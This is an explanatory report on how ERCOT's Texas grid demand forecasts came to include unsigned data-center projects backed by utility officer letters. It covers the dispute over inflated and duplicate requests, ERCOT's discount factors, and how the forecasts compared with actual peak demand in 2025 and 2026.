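# ERCOT's long-term load forecasts and the dispute over inflated data-center demand

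## How unsigned projects entered the Texas demand forecast

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the power grid that serves about 90% of Texas. It forecasts demand years ahead because new lines and power plants take years to build. In 2024 ERCOT expected demand to reach about 150 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. In April 2025 it raised that forecast to 208 GW, and a year later ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast of 368 GW by 2032. The highest demand recorded on the grid is 85.5 GW, in August 2023. Data centers account for most of the recent increases in the forecast, and many of them are projects whose developers have signed no agreement to connect. The dispute is over whether Texas should plan its grid around these unsigned projects.

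The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) is the state regulator that oversees ERCOT. A company needs a certificate from the PUCT to build a major transmission line. Before granting one, the PUCT considers whether the state needs the line, and ERCOT studies that need and makes a recommendation. The utilities that own the lines, called transmission providers, receive connection requests from customers and report to ERCOT how much load they expect to serve. In the industry, "load" means both demand and the customers who create it. A large load is a single site with a requested demand of 75 MW or more, usually a data center, a cryptocurrency mine or an industrial plant.

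Peak demand is the highest power draw on the grid at one time, in MW or GW. Energy is the power that customers use over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or, for a whole year, terawatt-hours. ERCOT executives Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) illustrated the difference for ERCOT's board in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* with two periods that shared a peak of 69,725 MW. Customers used 1,233,836 MWh in one and 1,534,895 MWh in the other, almost a quarter more. Planners size the grid for the peak, but ERCOT expects most large loads to draw constant power at all hours and in all seasons (*Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs*, 2024), so they increase energy use faster than peak demand. In ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast Mid-Year Update* (2024), peak demand grows by 72% between 2024 and 2030 while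 annual energy more than doubles.

### How ERCOT builds the forecast

ERCOT starts its long-term forecast with econometric regressions that relate hourly demand in eight weather zones to temperature, the calendar and the number of homes, businesses and industrial sites, with growth driven by economic projections from Moody's. It then adds electric vehicles and existing crypto mines and subtracts rooftop solar. The 2024 forecast counted the mines at only 15% of their normal consumption because miners tend to switch off when summer prices spike. Finally, ERCOT adds the new large loads that transmission providers report.

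ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) defines two labels for these large loads. A load is labeled a contract if all parties have signed an agreement and the customer has made a financial commitment. The officer letter label is for requests without a signed agreement that an officer of the transmission provider has attested to ERCOT, in writing, are viable. The data behind the July 2024 forecast show how much demand falls under each label for a late-afternoon summer peak in 2029.

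| Layer | Change (MW) | Running total (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Econometric base | | 88,238 |
| Electric vehicles | +469 | 88,707 |
| Crypto mines at 15% | +1,057 | 89,765 |
| Rooftop solar | −4,436 | 85,328 |
| Large loads under contract | +21,036 | 106,365 |
| Large loads with officer letters | +31,694 | 138,059 |

(ERCOT's headline figure for 2029 is slightly higher, 140,872 MW, because its model moves the peak to 10 p.m., when solar panels produce nothing.)

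The first four layers together grow by about 3 GW between 2024 and 2029, so population growth, electric cars and air conditioning have little net effect on the forecast. Nearly all of the increase depends on whether the large loads arrive, and the officer letters account for the largest part of it. ERCOT's older method, which counted only contracts, would have put the 2029 figure at about 106 GW instead of 138 GW.

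### What House Bill 5066 changed

In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), the sponsor of House Bill 5066 complained that under the older method, ERCOT ignored a large new load until the customer had posted financial security, usually close to the date the customer wanted power. By then, it could be years too late to start building a long transmission line. ERCOT also limited how much utilities' forecasts could raise the total. For each weather zone, it compared their forecasts with its own for an unusually hot year. If theirs were much higher, it used its own figure plus a fixed margin (7.5% in the 2024 planning cycle), though it could accept more at its "sole discretion".

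The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 5066* (2023) passed with almost no opposition, and LegiScan's *TX HB5066* (2023) records that it took effect on 13 June 2023. Its main clause on forecasts requires the PUCT, when it weighs the need for a transmission line that serves reliability, to consider historical load, forecast growth and load now seeking a connection, including "load for which the electric utility has yet to sign an interconnection agreement". The utility that would serve the load determines the amount. The law also cut the PUCT's time to decide on a new line from a year to 180 days, and had the PUCT order ERCOT to draw up a plan for the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas.

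The law's clause on unsigned load binds the PUCT, and Vegas and colleagues told the board in April 2025 that the law "did not directly apply to ERCOT". The policy entered ERCOT's planning through two changes to its own rulebooks, NPRR1180 and PGRR107. People in the industry nonetheless soon described the law as one about ERCOT's forecast. The Texas Tribune quoted Mark Bell, the president of a utility association, as saying that it allowed grid operators to count unsigned customers if the utility thought a project serious. The trade reporter Egan (2024) wrote in *Data Centers, Oil & Gas Industry to Drive Surge in Texas Electricity Demand* that lawmakers had required ERCOT to plan for such load. That was certainly the sponsor's aim, and ERCOT itself often used the same shorthand.

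Those changes began before the bill became law. The first version of NPRR1180, ERCOT's *Inclusion of Forecasted Load in Planning Analyses* (2023), is dated 11 May 2023, two weeks before the legislature finished work on the bill. Oncor, a transmission provider, sponsored it to carry out a PUCT rule of December 2022, which already required ERCOT to take account of load seeking a connection if "quantifiable evidence" supported it.

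It took another year and a half to settle what counted as evidence. In December 2023, two ERCOT employees argued for a narrow reading of the new law in *NPRR Comments* (Yan and Golen, 2023). They wrote that the PUCT had to consider unsigned load but did not have to approve a line on that basis, and that the law did not address ERCOT's own assessment of need. They proposed that ERCOT still study a line if the provider insisted, but withhold its endorsement where the need depended on load without credible evidence. The PUCT could then judge the numbers itself.

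Yan and Golen objected to load with no evidence behind it. In the *Planning Guide Revision Request* (2023), a companion filing of the same date, ERCOT agreed that a letter from a provider's officer could count as quantifiable evidence if the information was credible. ERCOT would have kept the discretion to decide.

The final text gave most of that discretion up. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2025) sets out the definition of "Substantiated Load", which needs any one of three supports:

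- an executed interconnection agreement or other agreement;
- an independent third-party forecast that ERCOT has deemed credible;
- a letter from an officer of a transmission provider attesting to the load, signed agreement or not.

ERCOT judges whether an outside forecast is credible, but the definition contains no such test for a letter. If a provider offers none of the three, ERCOT will not review the proposed line. This is stricter than what Yan and Golen had suggested, but a provider can meet the requirement with a letter from its own officer. The marked-up text in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024) shows that the companion change, PGRR107, replaced the cap on utilities' forecasts and the "sole discretion" clause with a duty to add all Substantiated Load. According to Vegas and colleagues, the most important difference from the old process is that ERCOT "must accept TSP officer-attested letters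 as reasonable" (TSP is ERCOT's abbreviation for a transmission provider).

Before the vote, at committee meetings in October and November 2024, several ERCOT members complained that providers had no standard way of deciding which load to report, and worried that the load might never materialize. The Office of Public Utility Counsel, which represents small customers, asked ERCOT to validate the forecasts more thoroughly first, and ERCOT's independent market monitor made its support conditional on ERCOT being able to apply "reasonable methods" to the data. Four committee members abstained and none voted against. The PUCT approved both changes in January 2025, and NPRR1180 took effect on 1 February.

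### The forecasts of 2024

By then ERCOT had been counting load backed by officer letters for most of a year. For its 2024 transmission plan, it invited providers either to agree to its load levels or to submit evidence for higher ones, and it accepted the same three kinds of evidence that the rules later required it to accept. According to ERCOT's *2024 RTP Load Review Final Update* (2024), providers added about 62 GW to a starting level of 94 GW for 2030. Officer letters supported 64% of the addition (roughly 40 GW), signed contracts 31%, and a study of the Permian Basin by the consultancy S&P Global the remaining 5%. Adding electric vehicles and subtracting rooftop solar brought the total to 152,464 MW.

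ERCOT (2024) announced on 23 April that its demand forecast for 2030 was 40,000 MW higher than the previous year's. In June its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, repeated the estimate of about 150 GW to a Texas Senate committee. The July forecast put the 2030 peak at 147,977 MW, slightly below the April total. The difference is probably due in part to weather assumptions, since the July forecast assumes an average summer while the transmission plan starts from a hot year.

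ERCOT also tested a case with about 20 GW less load in its *2024 RTP 345-kV Plan and Texas 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan Comparison* (2025). In that case, Texas would still need major portions of the new lines, but the cost of the larger plan would fall from $33 billion to $24 billion. This fits the range of 130 to 148 GW for 2030 that ERCOT later gave as the basis of its 2024 plan. The bottom of that range is about 45 GW above record peak demand.

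ERCOT (2024) put the new plan's load for 2030 at 35.7% above what the previous plan had shown for 2029. In its December report, it attributed more than 50 GW of added load to House Bill 5066 and economic growth together, without separating the two. The layers in the July forecast allow a rough estimate of how much came from the change of method and how much from growth in Texas. Projects with letters account for about 32 GW in 2029, which ERCOT would have left out a year earlier. The 21 GW under contract would have counted under either method. Some of the projects with letters would no doubt have signed contracts eventually, so the change of method partly brought forward load that later forecasts would have included.

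ERCOT also included unsigned load in a report where no rule required it. The report, published twice a year, compares expected generating capacity with expected peak demand. The gap between them, as a percentage of that demand, is the reserve margin. NPRR1180 and PGRR107 directly govern only transmission planning, and Vegas and colleagues acknowledged that ERCOT was free to choose another forecast for this report. The February 2025 edition nevertheless used load that met the new criteria. For summer 2026, it showed a reserve margin of 5.2% in the hour of highest demand and −6.2%, a shortage, in the hour when demand net of wind and solar output is highest. Henry, in *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report*, a commentary from the regional reliability body Texas RE, pointed out that the report required less commitment from new loads than the national reliability assessment does. ERCOT had meanwhile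 made its test for new power plants stricter, which reduced the margin further.

### The provider forecast of April 2025

In early 2025 ERCOT again asked transmission providers to report their large loads. Adding all these loads to ERCOT's own base forecast, at full size and on the providers' dates, gives what can be called the provider forecast. ERCOT published it alongside a discounted version. The table compares the provider forecast with the July 2024 forecast.

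| Year | July 2024 forecast (GW) | April 2025 provider forecast (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 90 | 94 |
| 2026 | 106 | 109 |
| 2027 | 121 | 138 |
| 2028 | 137 | 173 |
| 2029 | 141 | 197 |
| 2030 | 148 | 208 |
| 2031 | 150 | 218 |

The two forecasts barely differ for 2025 and 2026, but they diverge in 2027, and by 2030 the newer one is 60 GW higher. So almost all of the added load was at least two years from its connection date when the providers reported it, and no one could yet check it against metered use.

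Data centers make up most of the difference. Their forecast 2030 demand rose by 48 GW, from 29,614 MW to 77,965 MW. Vegas and colleagues attributed most of the new growth to data centers with officer letters. The number of loads with letters tripled from 92 to 281, and the number under contract doubled from 64 to 132.

But the number of providers that answered also rose, from 7 to 17, so demand for connections may not have tripled in a year. The average provider reported 13 loads with letters in 2024 and between 16 and 17 in 2025, and average data-center load per provider rose by only 8%. Wider reporting could therefore explain most of the increase, in which case some of the "new" load would be requests that existed in 2024 but had not been reported to ERCOT.

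The averages probably overstate this, since transmission providers differ enormously in size. The seven that answered in 2024 seem likely to have included the largest utilities. If so, the ten newcomers each added fewer requests, and more of the growth came from new projects in the original seven's territory. Comparing the same seven providers in both years would show how much more, but ERCOT's presentation gives only totals.

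## The case for planning on the reported demand and the case that it is inflated

Almost no one defends the forecast of 368 GW as a prediction. In ERCOT's April 2026 announcement, Vegas called it "higher than expected future load growth". *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) reported that by July his figure for 2032 was about 175 GW. People who want Texas to plan on reported demand argue only that planners should count customers who have not yet signed, because power lines take longer to build than data centers. Their opponents reply that requests cost so little to make that the total is a poor guide to future demand.

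### The case for building ahead of signatures

An overhead transmission line in the United States takes more than ten years on average to plan and build, and a large gas plant takes about four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). A data center takes two or three years, and some customers want theirs in six to nine months, according to the consultancy London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). These times support the complaint by the sponsor of House Bill 5066 that a utility starts building too late if it waits for the customer to commit. ERCOT (2026) likewise wrote in June that developers can now build large loads faster than its planning process can study and approve the lines to serve them.

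Oil producers in the Permian Basin were already short of transmission lines in 2024. More than a third of the growth in that year's forecast came from the basin, where producers are switching from gas and diesel to electricity. Michael Lozano of the Permian Basin Petroleum Association told The Texas Tribune that the most important problem was "the lack of transmission". Producers are also unlikely to file duplicate requests, because an oil field cannot move to another utility's territory.

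Data-center developers complain instead that by the time a utility finishes studying one project, others nearby have asked to connect and the results are out of date, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (2026) explained. That is a reason to plan for all the expected load in an area together, but developers can make this complaint without defending the total. Cully Cavness, co-founder of the developer Crusoe, supported stricter financial requirements that would "trim down this ghost-load problem", according to Argus Media's *Texas power sector seeks 'real' load behind AI hype* (2026).

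The utilities' side also points to safeguards. According to Mark Bell of the Association of Electric Companies of Texas, utilities count an unsigned project only if they consider it "very likely to interconnect", and the PUCT still judges each major line. An inflated forecast therefore need not lead to an unnecessary line. But the commissioners use the same forecasts to judge those lines. One of them, Courtney Hjaltman, said that every decision they make "really depends on the accuracy of the forecast", The Texas Tribune reported.

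Some academics would accept a forecast that is too high. Michael Webber, an energy professor at the University of Texas at Austin, said in 2024 that in ERCOT's place he would "rather over predict" than risk a shortage. According to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026), Ed Hirs of the University of Houston thought the 368 GW figure was probably inaccurate but useful as a signal that the grid needs huge investment.

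### How one data center becomes several requests

A developer that wants to build one data center usually has several possible sites. It asks the utility at each site what a connection would cost and when power would be available, and signs a contract only after hearing the answers. Until the recent reforms, a developer in Texas could join the queue by filling out an information form, so it made sense to file at every site and choose later. London Economics International quotes a former PUCT commissioner as saying that when a place in the queue costs less than it is likely to be worth, "you'll buy queue positions all day long".

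Utilities can also receive requests for the same project from different companies. An executive at the pipeline company Williams described "double and triple" counting, which happens because several firms are each developing a piece of one project. Land speculators file requests too. They may have no tenant or financing, but a claim on grid power raises the price they can sell a site for. Argus Media reported that developers and utilities at a Houston conference called these "ghost" applications.

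Developers can also request more power than they will use. Utilities in several other states discourage this by charging large customers for at least 50% to 85% of their contracted capacity, whether they use it or not, but these terms have no effect on developers that have not signed a contract.

A developer planning a single 300 MW data center might apply at five sites in Texas and ask for 500 MW at each. If each site belongs to a different utility and an officer at each utility attests to the request, the forecast grows by 2,500 MW. All five officers may be acting in good faith, since each has a real customer with a plausible plan. Officer letters can keep out frivolous requests, but an officer who sees only one utility's customers can't detect duplicates elsewhere. A further request in another state, such as Georgia, inflates the Texas total only if the developer builds there instead.

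In 2024, Katie Coleman, a lawyer for the Texas Association of Manufacturers, whose members are large power users, said data-center companies could be "shopping around for places to do business". Joshua Rhodes, who models the Texas grid at the University of Texas at Austin, has said companies filed the same project in five or six locations at once, according to the energy firm VECKTA (2026).

These accounts describe the practice, but no one appears to have published a count of duplicate requests in Texas, and the records would make counting them difficult. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues examined a log, provided by ERCOT, of 244 connection requests and found that most of the large projects due between 2027 and 2032 had no identifying information. The nearest measure of scale comes from Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on data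 centers in 2025 and saw its queue fall from 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the requests that disappeared were presumably real projects that had become too expensive, so the drop doesn't measure duplicates alone.

### What the April 2026 queue shows

ERCOT's large-load queue lists the large loads that have asked to connect, at any stage of study. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that in October 2025 the queue held just over 200 GW, nearly three times as much as 11 months earlier, and included 80 projects larger than 1 GW each. By April 2026 the queue had more than doubled from its October size. ERCOT (2026) divided the queue by stage.

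| Stage | Requested load (GW) | Share of queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved but not operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Observed running | 5.9 | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Most of these projects could not be running yet even if every one of them were real, because the requests run to 2033 and more than half of the load joined the queue in the previous six months. The 1% at the last stage is therefore not a success rate. The lack of a study does not make a project speculative either, since every project starts without one.

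Vegas attributed more than 250 GW of the April forecast to large loads, but only about 125 GW in the queue had reached the study stage. If the forecast and the queue cover the same projects, ERCOT had no study to support at least half of the large load in the forecast.

Publicly announced projects add up to far less than the ERCOT queue. At the end of July 2025, the queue held more than 181 GW due by 2030, according to S&P Global. A commercial database that Rosenberg and colleagues used listed 29.3 GW of data centers under construction or planned in the ERCOT region that month. Developers often keep projects secret at first, and the queue also includes factories and other industrial sites, but secrecy would have to be very common to explain a sixfold difference.

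### Could Texas supply this much power?

Rhodes told CNBC in December 2025 that there was "no way we can physically put this much steel in the ground", a remark Friedman quotes in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*. ERCOT's history supports him. Vegas and colleagues told the board that developers added more than 27 GW of gas plants over five years in the early 2000s, and almost 25 GW of wind and solar in the three years before April 2025. By comparison, the provider forecast of April 2025 had peak demand rising by 114 GW in five years.

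In 2024, the Sierra Club's Texas conservation director, Cyrus Reed, warned that some projects might never materialize. The Sierra Club later wrote that not even ERCOT believed the 2032 figure, because Texas has neither the power plants nor the transmission lines to meet it. Its *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* lists only about 4.6 GW of new gas capacity with signed connection agreements and a start date by 2030, compared with 26 GW of solar and 21 GW of batteries.

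The analytics firm Ascend Analytics has tried to estimate how much load new plants could serve. In May 2025 it expected a peak of 119 GW in 2030 and thought that 71% of the new load waiting to connect would have no matching supply by then, according to Latitude Media's *Is the Texas grid overestimating load growth*. By August 2026 it had raised that share to more than 80%, according to *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026). Ascend blames shortages of gas turbines, long development times and delays in connecting new plants. Wilden notes that Ascend's newer peak estimate, 120 GW, also depends on an assumed 55.4% success rate for proposed loads, which matches a figure ERCOT had calculated from early projects.

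Vistra, which generates and sells power in Texas, expects load to grow about 5% a year through at least 2030. If peak demand grew at that rate from 85.5 GW in 2025, it would reach about 109 GW in 2030, a little over half the provider forecast.

Some data centers are getting around the shortage by building their own power plants, according to S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025). Texas can therefore have more data centers than the grid alone could supply. But data centers with their own plants draw less from the grid, so this does little to make the forecasts of grid demand more plausible.

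### Could chipmakers fill the data centers?

London Economics International tested the forecasts against the supply of AI chips. It added up data-center forecasts for regions with 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case where there was a choice, and found growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030. From the number of chips the world's factories could make and the power each would need, including cooling and other equipment, it estimated that the new chips could support 63 GW of data centers worldwide. The US forecasts would therefore require more than 90% of the new chips, but the United States buys slightly less than half of the world's chips.

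The provider forecast for Texas looks even less plausible by this test. It included 78 GW of data centers in 2030, more than the consultancy thought new chips could support worldwide.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that chip production will grow by 10.7% a year. London Economics International calls this generous because the semiconductor industry grew by 6.1% a year over the previous decade. But output of AI chips can grow much faster than the industry as a whole if manufacturers shift capacity from other products, so I expect the true ceiling to be higher than 63 GW.

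The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, also commissioned the report. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), a separate review of market analysts' work, reached the milder conclusion that US utilities' data-center forecasts are probably about 25 GW too high.

### A forecast built from identifiable projects

ERCOT hired the consultancy DNV to forecast data-center demand without relying mainly on the utilities' reports. The resulting paper by Rosenberg and colleagues is only partly independent, since two of its authors work for ERCOT. The team began with the commercial database and the request log, checked a sample of sites against permits, satellite images, press reports and interviews with developers, and then estimated when the projects would open. The table shows the estimated capacity of data centers and crypto mines in the ERCOT region.

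| Year | Low (GW) | Base (GW) | High (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 2026 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 30.7 |
| 2027 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| 2028 | 39.8 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| 2030 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 45.8 |

The three cases converge by 2030 because they differ mainly in how quickly the projects open and because they leave out projects that entered the pipeline after 2025, so the narrow range at the end is not a sign of certainty. For later years, the team took national forecasts and estimated Texas's share from each county's population, power prices, fiber-optic lines and existing data centers. This gave a base case of 42 GW in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035.

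These results partly support both sides. The team judged that a large share of the announced projects would probably be completed, which would quadruple capacity in five years. But the total capacity for 2030 is little more than half of the 78 GW in the provider forecast, and the team expected demand to be lower than capacity. Using meter data from 54 sites, it estimated that data centers and crypto mines would draw only 14.1 GW on summer afternoons in 2035 in the base case and 17.4 GW in the high case.

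The afternoon estimates could easily be too low. Only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centers, while 13 were crypto mines, which tend to switch off when power is expensive. The team also measured demand between 4 and 6 p.m., but ERCOT's 2024 forecast showed the peak moving to 10 p.m. by 2029.

### How officer letters produced a shortage on paper

The February 2025 reserve report shows that counting unsigned load can change how safe the grid appears. With officer-letter load included in demand, the summer 2026 margin was −6.2% in the hour when demand net of wind and solar is highest, usually in the evening. ERCOT therefore expected 93.8 MW of capacity for every 100 MW of demand in that hour.

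A demand estimate about 6% lower would have removed the shortage. That is between 6 and 7 GW if demand in that hour was close to the 106 GW that ERCOT had forecast for the 2026 peak. Rhodes told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the numbers looked bad because ERCOT had assumed 52 GW of new load in four years, which he did not think was possible. The energy consultant Doug Lewin called the assumptions "irredeemably flawed", but Vegas said that the state's growth meant "action is needed today".

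The letters were only one cause. Michael Jewell, an energy lawyer, objected that ERCOT had undervalued wind and solar and ignored that large customers use less power when prices rise. ERCOT's scenarios with slower demand growth and faster construction mostly showed enough supply.

In December 2025, after ERCOT had begun to discount the reported loads, it put the margin for the hour of highest demand in summer 2026 at 18.3%, up from 5.2% in the February report. New plants may explain part of the improvement. When demand set a record in July 2026, the grid had more than 20 GW to spare, but this was at about 5 p.m., when solar panels were still producing plenty of power.

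### What each error would cost

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the results of overbuilding in the Pacific Northwest. Around 1970, forecasters there assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year, and a public power agency began building five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short of the forecast, and the agency completed only one plant. In 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

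Texans have some protection against a repeat, because private companies build most of the state's power plants and lose their own money if demand does not appear. But customers pay for transmission lines through their bills. In ERCOT's comparison of transmission plans, about 20 GW of extra load raised the cost by $9 billion. If that load never arrives, existing customers must cover the cost without new customers to share it. Patricia Zavala of the nonprofit PowerHouse Texas worries most about households on low or fixed incomes.

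Underbuilding can cause blackouts. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had prepared for, and grid operators cut off power to nearly half a million people. A data center, however, cannot draw grid power until a utility connects it. If Texas builds too few lines for data centers, they will usually wait or go elsewhere. Brent Nelson of Ascend said of the demand for power that "if it can't get met, it's not coming online".

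Webber's argument for erring high is weaker for lines that would serve only unsigned data centers, because developers would bear most of the cost of a delay, while all customers would share the cost of an unused line. The argument is stronger for the Permian Basin, where the demand is tied to known oil fields, and for the ordinary growth that PUCT chairman Thomas Gleeson says will continue "beyond data centers".

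Inflated requests also hurt developers with real projects. ERCOT designed its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025. Each speculative request takes up engineers' time and can change the study results for nearby projects.

### Do utilities gain from high forecasts?

Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so a forecast that justifies more transmission lines can increase their profits. London Economics International argues that utilities have little reason to be skeptical of new load. Its argument concerns utilities that own both power plants and lines. The largest transmission providers in ERCOT own only lines, so they gain nothing from extra power plants, but they have the same incentive to build lines.

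Bell's assurance that the utilities count only serious projects is the closest they have come to a reply. They also take some risk, since regulators can refuse to let a utility recover money spent imprudently. Neither point rules out bias, but there is no direct evidence of it, and duplicate requests would inflate the forecast even if every utility reported honestly. Comparing the load in each utility's letters with the load that later appeared would be a better test than arguing about motives.

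Gleeson said in March 2026 that there was not "a lot of confidence in the numbers". Yet the PUCT had declined to let ERCOT leave out certain unsigned loads until it refined its method, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT, PUC Refining Future Load Projections*. A regulator can doubt the total without knowing which projects to remove. The two sides disagree about how much of the requested load will appear, and about whether ERCOT and the PUCT can identify it in advance. If they can, Texas could start building for customers who haven't signed yet, without building for projects that will never arrive.

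## How much of the requested demand has appeared

By early 2025, some reported large loads had passed their planned start dates, so ERCOT could compare requested demand with actual demand. Projects were opening late, data centers were drawing about half the power they had requested, and many loads with officer letters weren't running at all. In April 2025 ERCOT used averages from these findings to discount every large load in the provider forecast, so it didn't have to decide which projects were real.

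### How the discount works

The adjusted forecast delays the start of every new large load by 180 days. According to Vegas and colleagues, loads due between 2022 and 2024 started about 220 days late on average. The ERCOT report on the forecast gives the average as 180 days and doesn't explain the difference.

ERCOT then counts data centers, other than crypto mines, at 49.8% of the power they requested. That is the average share of their original requests that sites due between 2022 and 2024 used at their peak.

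ERCOT cuts all loads with officer letters to 55.4%, the share of such loads due in 2024 that had started by February 2025. A load counted as started even if it was drawing only a fraction of its planned power.

Both cuts apply to a data center with an officer letter. In *2025 RTP Load Update*, Haesler (2025), ERCOT's manager of transmission planning, gave the example of a 100 MW data center that counts as 27.6 MW. The next table applies the same arithmetic to a 1,000 MW data center due on 1 June 2027, assuming it requests full power from the first day. The last two rows show variants that ERCOT uses for transmission planning and for its own budget.

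| Forecast | Starting date | Under contract (MW) | With officer letter (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider forecast | 1 June 2027 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adjusted forecast | 28 November 2027 | 498 | 276 |
| Transmission planning | 1 June 2027 | 1,000 | 276 |
| ERCOT's fee budget | 31 May 2028 | 498 | 100 |

The delay also removes this data center from the adjusted forecast for the summer peak of 2027. The 49.8% cut applies only to data centers, so a factory of the same size would count as 1,000 MW under contract or 554 MW with a letter.

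### What remained after the cuts

The adjusted forecast is much lower than the provider forecast, especially in later years.

| Year | Provider forecast (GW) | Adjusted forecast (GW) | Difference (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 94 | 85.8 | 8 |
| 2026 | 109 | 94.7 | 14 |
| 2027 | 138 | 104.3 | 34 |
| 2028 | 173 | 121.5 | 51 |
| 2029 | 197 | 128.9 | 68 |
| 2030 | 208 | 138.9 | 69 |
| 2031 | 218 | 144.5 | 73 |

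The adjusted forecast still has peak demand growing by 59 GW in six years. Energy use grows by 13.6% a year, compared with 3.1% a year between 2014 and 2024. The forecast peak for 2030 falls within the range of 130 to 148 GW that ERCOT used in its 2024 transmission plan, so the discount mostly canceled the increase from the new requests.

ERCOT's older method, which counted only contracts, would have forecast less than 120 GW for 2031, according to a chart in *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025* (Lamb and Morris, 2025). The same chart shows 340 GW if ERCOT counted every inquiry that providers had received.

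### Different discounts for different purposes

ERCOT could use the adjusted forecast in its reserve reports, but to use it for transmission planning, it needed the PUCT to grant an exception to the rule on officer letters. S&P Global reported that ERCOT filed further arguments on 4 June 2025 against having to use the higher forecast. The PUCT granted the exception the next day.

The approved version is less strict than the adjusted forecast. It drops the 180-day delay and counts contracts in full, which raises the total for 2031 to between 150 and 156 GW. ERCOT found that data centers use half of what they request, but it didn't separate contracts from letters, so a contract doesn't prove that a site will use its full capacity. The approved version probably counts contracts in full because a customer with a signed agreement can expect the utility to have the capacity ready.

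The discount also has a large exception. When a provider proposes a line, ERCOT starts its analysis from the adjusted forecast but still accepts the provider's own forecast in the review, so undiscounted officer letters can help justify individual lines.

ERCOT was more cautious when forecasting for its own budget. It funds itself through a fee on the energy customers use, so it collects too little if it overestimates that energy. For the fee forecast, it assumed a 365-day delay for large loads and counted only 20% of the energy from loads with officer letters. Vegas and colleagues described this as a "conservative funding base" and gave no evidence for the 20% figure.

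A careful budget should assume low revenue, just as a careful transmission plan may assume high demand, so the 20% may not be ERCOT's true opinion of the letters, though critics could read it that way. It does show that ERCOT was unwilling to rely on the 55.4% rate when budgeting its own income.

### How reliable are the factors?

The 55.4% rate doesn't distinguish between projects that were late and projects that would never open. Suppose every load that had an officer letter and was due in 2024 was real, the due dates were spread evenly across the year, and each load started 220 days late. Between 49% and 56% of them would have been running in February 2025, depending on the day ERCOT checked. Delay alone could produce the observed rate. Because the adjusted forecast applies both this rate and a separate delay, it may count lateness twice.

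There is also a bias in the other direction, because the success rate of projects due within months is probably too high for projects due in 2030. Projects due within months usually have land, equipment and a customer. Those due in 2030 have had less time to fail, and their developers may still be comparing sites in several states.

The 49.8% factor has a similar problem. Data centers add servers gradually, so a site that opened in late 2024 might have been using half its requested power in early 2025 and might use far more later, but ERCOT applies the same percentage through 2031. On the other hand, ERCOT measured each site's consumption at that site's own peak, and the site may use less when the whole grid peaks.

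ERCOT's report doesn't give the number of sites behind any of the factors. The sample of officer letters probably contained no more than 92 loads, the number that providers reported in 2024. It can't have included many campuses of more than 1 GW, since all the large loads running by April 2026 added up to only 5.9 GW. A campus that size may need new transmission lines and its own power plant, which makes delays more likely, but it may also be backed by a wealthy technology company. The small early projects don't show which of these matters more.

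More recent data suggest a similar level of use. By May 2026 ERCOT had approved 9,062 MW of large loads to start drawing power, and their observed peak use that month was 4,145 MW, or 46% (ERCOT, 2026). This figure includes crypto mines and approved sites that had not opened, so it isn't a direct update of the 49.8% factor.

### The forecasts against two summers

According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Power surge*, demand in 2025 peaked at 83.7 GW on 18 August, below the peaks of 2023 and 2024. The 2023 record stood until July 2026. On 22 July, demand reached 91,134 MW between 5 and 6 p.m., according to ERCOT's preliminary count (ERCOT, 2026). Later counts differ slightly, but in late October *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026) still listed that day's peak as the record.

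The table compares these peaks with the forecasts, including the one for summer 2026 reported in Electrical Contractor's *Electricity Demand Could Break Records This Summer in Texas* (2026).

| Forecast | 2025 peak (GW) | 2026 peak (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 forecast | 90 | 106 |
| Provider forecast, April 2025 | 94 | 109 |
| Adjusted forecast, April 2025 | 85.8 | 94.7 |
| Preliminary forecast, April 2026 | | 112 |
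| ERCOT's summer forecast, 2026 | | 92.2 |
| Actual peak | 83.7 | 91.1 |

The provider forecast, published two months before the summer began, was about 10 GW too high for that summer and 18 GW too high for 2026. The undiscounted forecast of April 2026 was even less accurate for 2026, although providers had another year of information and the summer was only weeks away. The Sierra Club reported that ERCOT had already replaced that forecast with a range of 90 to 98 GW. The actual peak was near the bottom of that range.

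The adjusted forecast was too high by only about 2 GW in 2025 and 3.5 GW in 2026. But the summer of 2026 was hot, and a forecast that assumes normal weather should be too low in a hot summer.

### Why peak demand is a weak test

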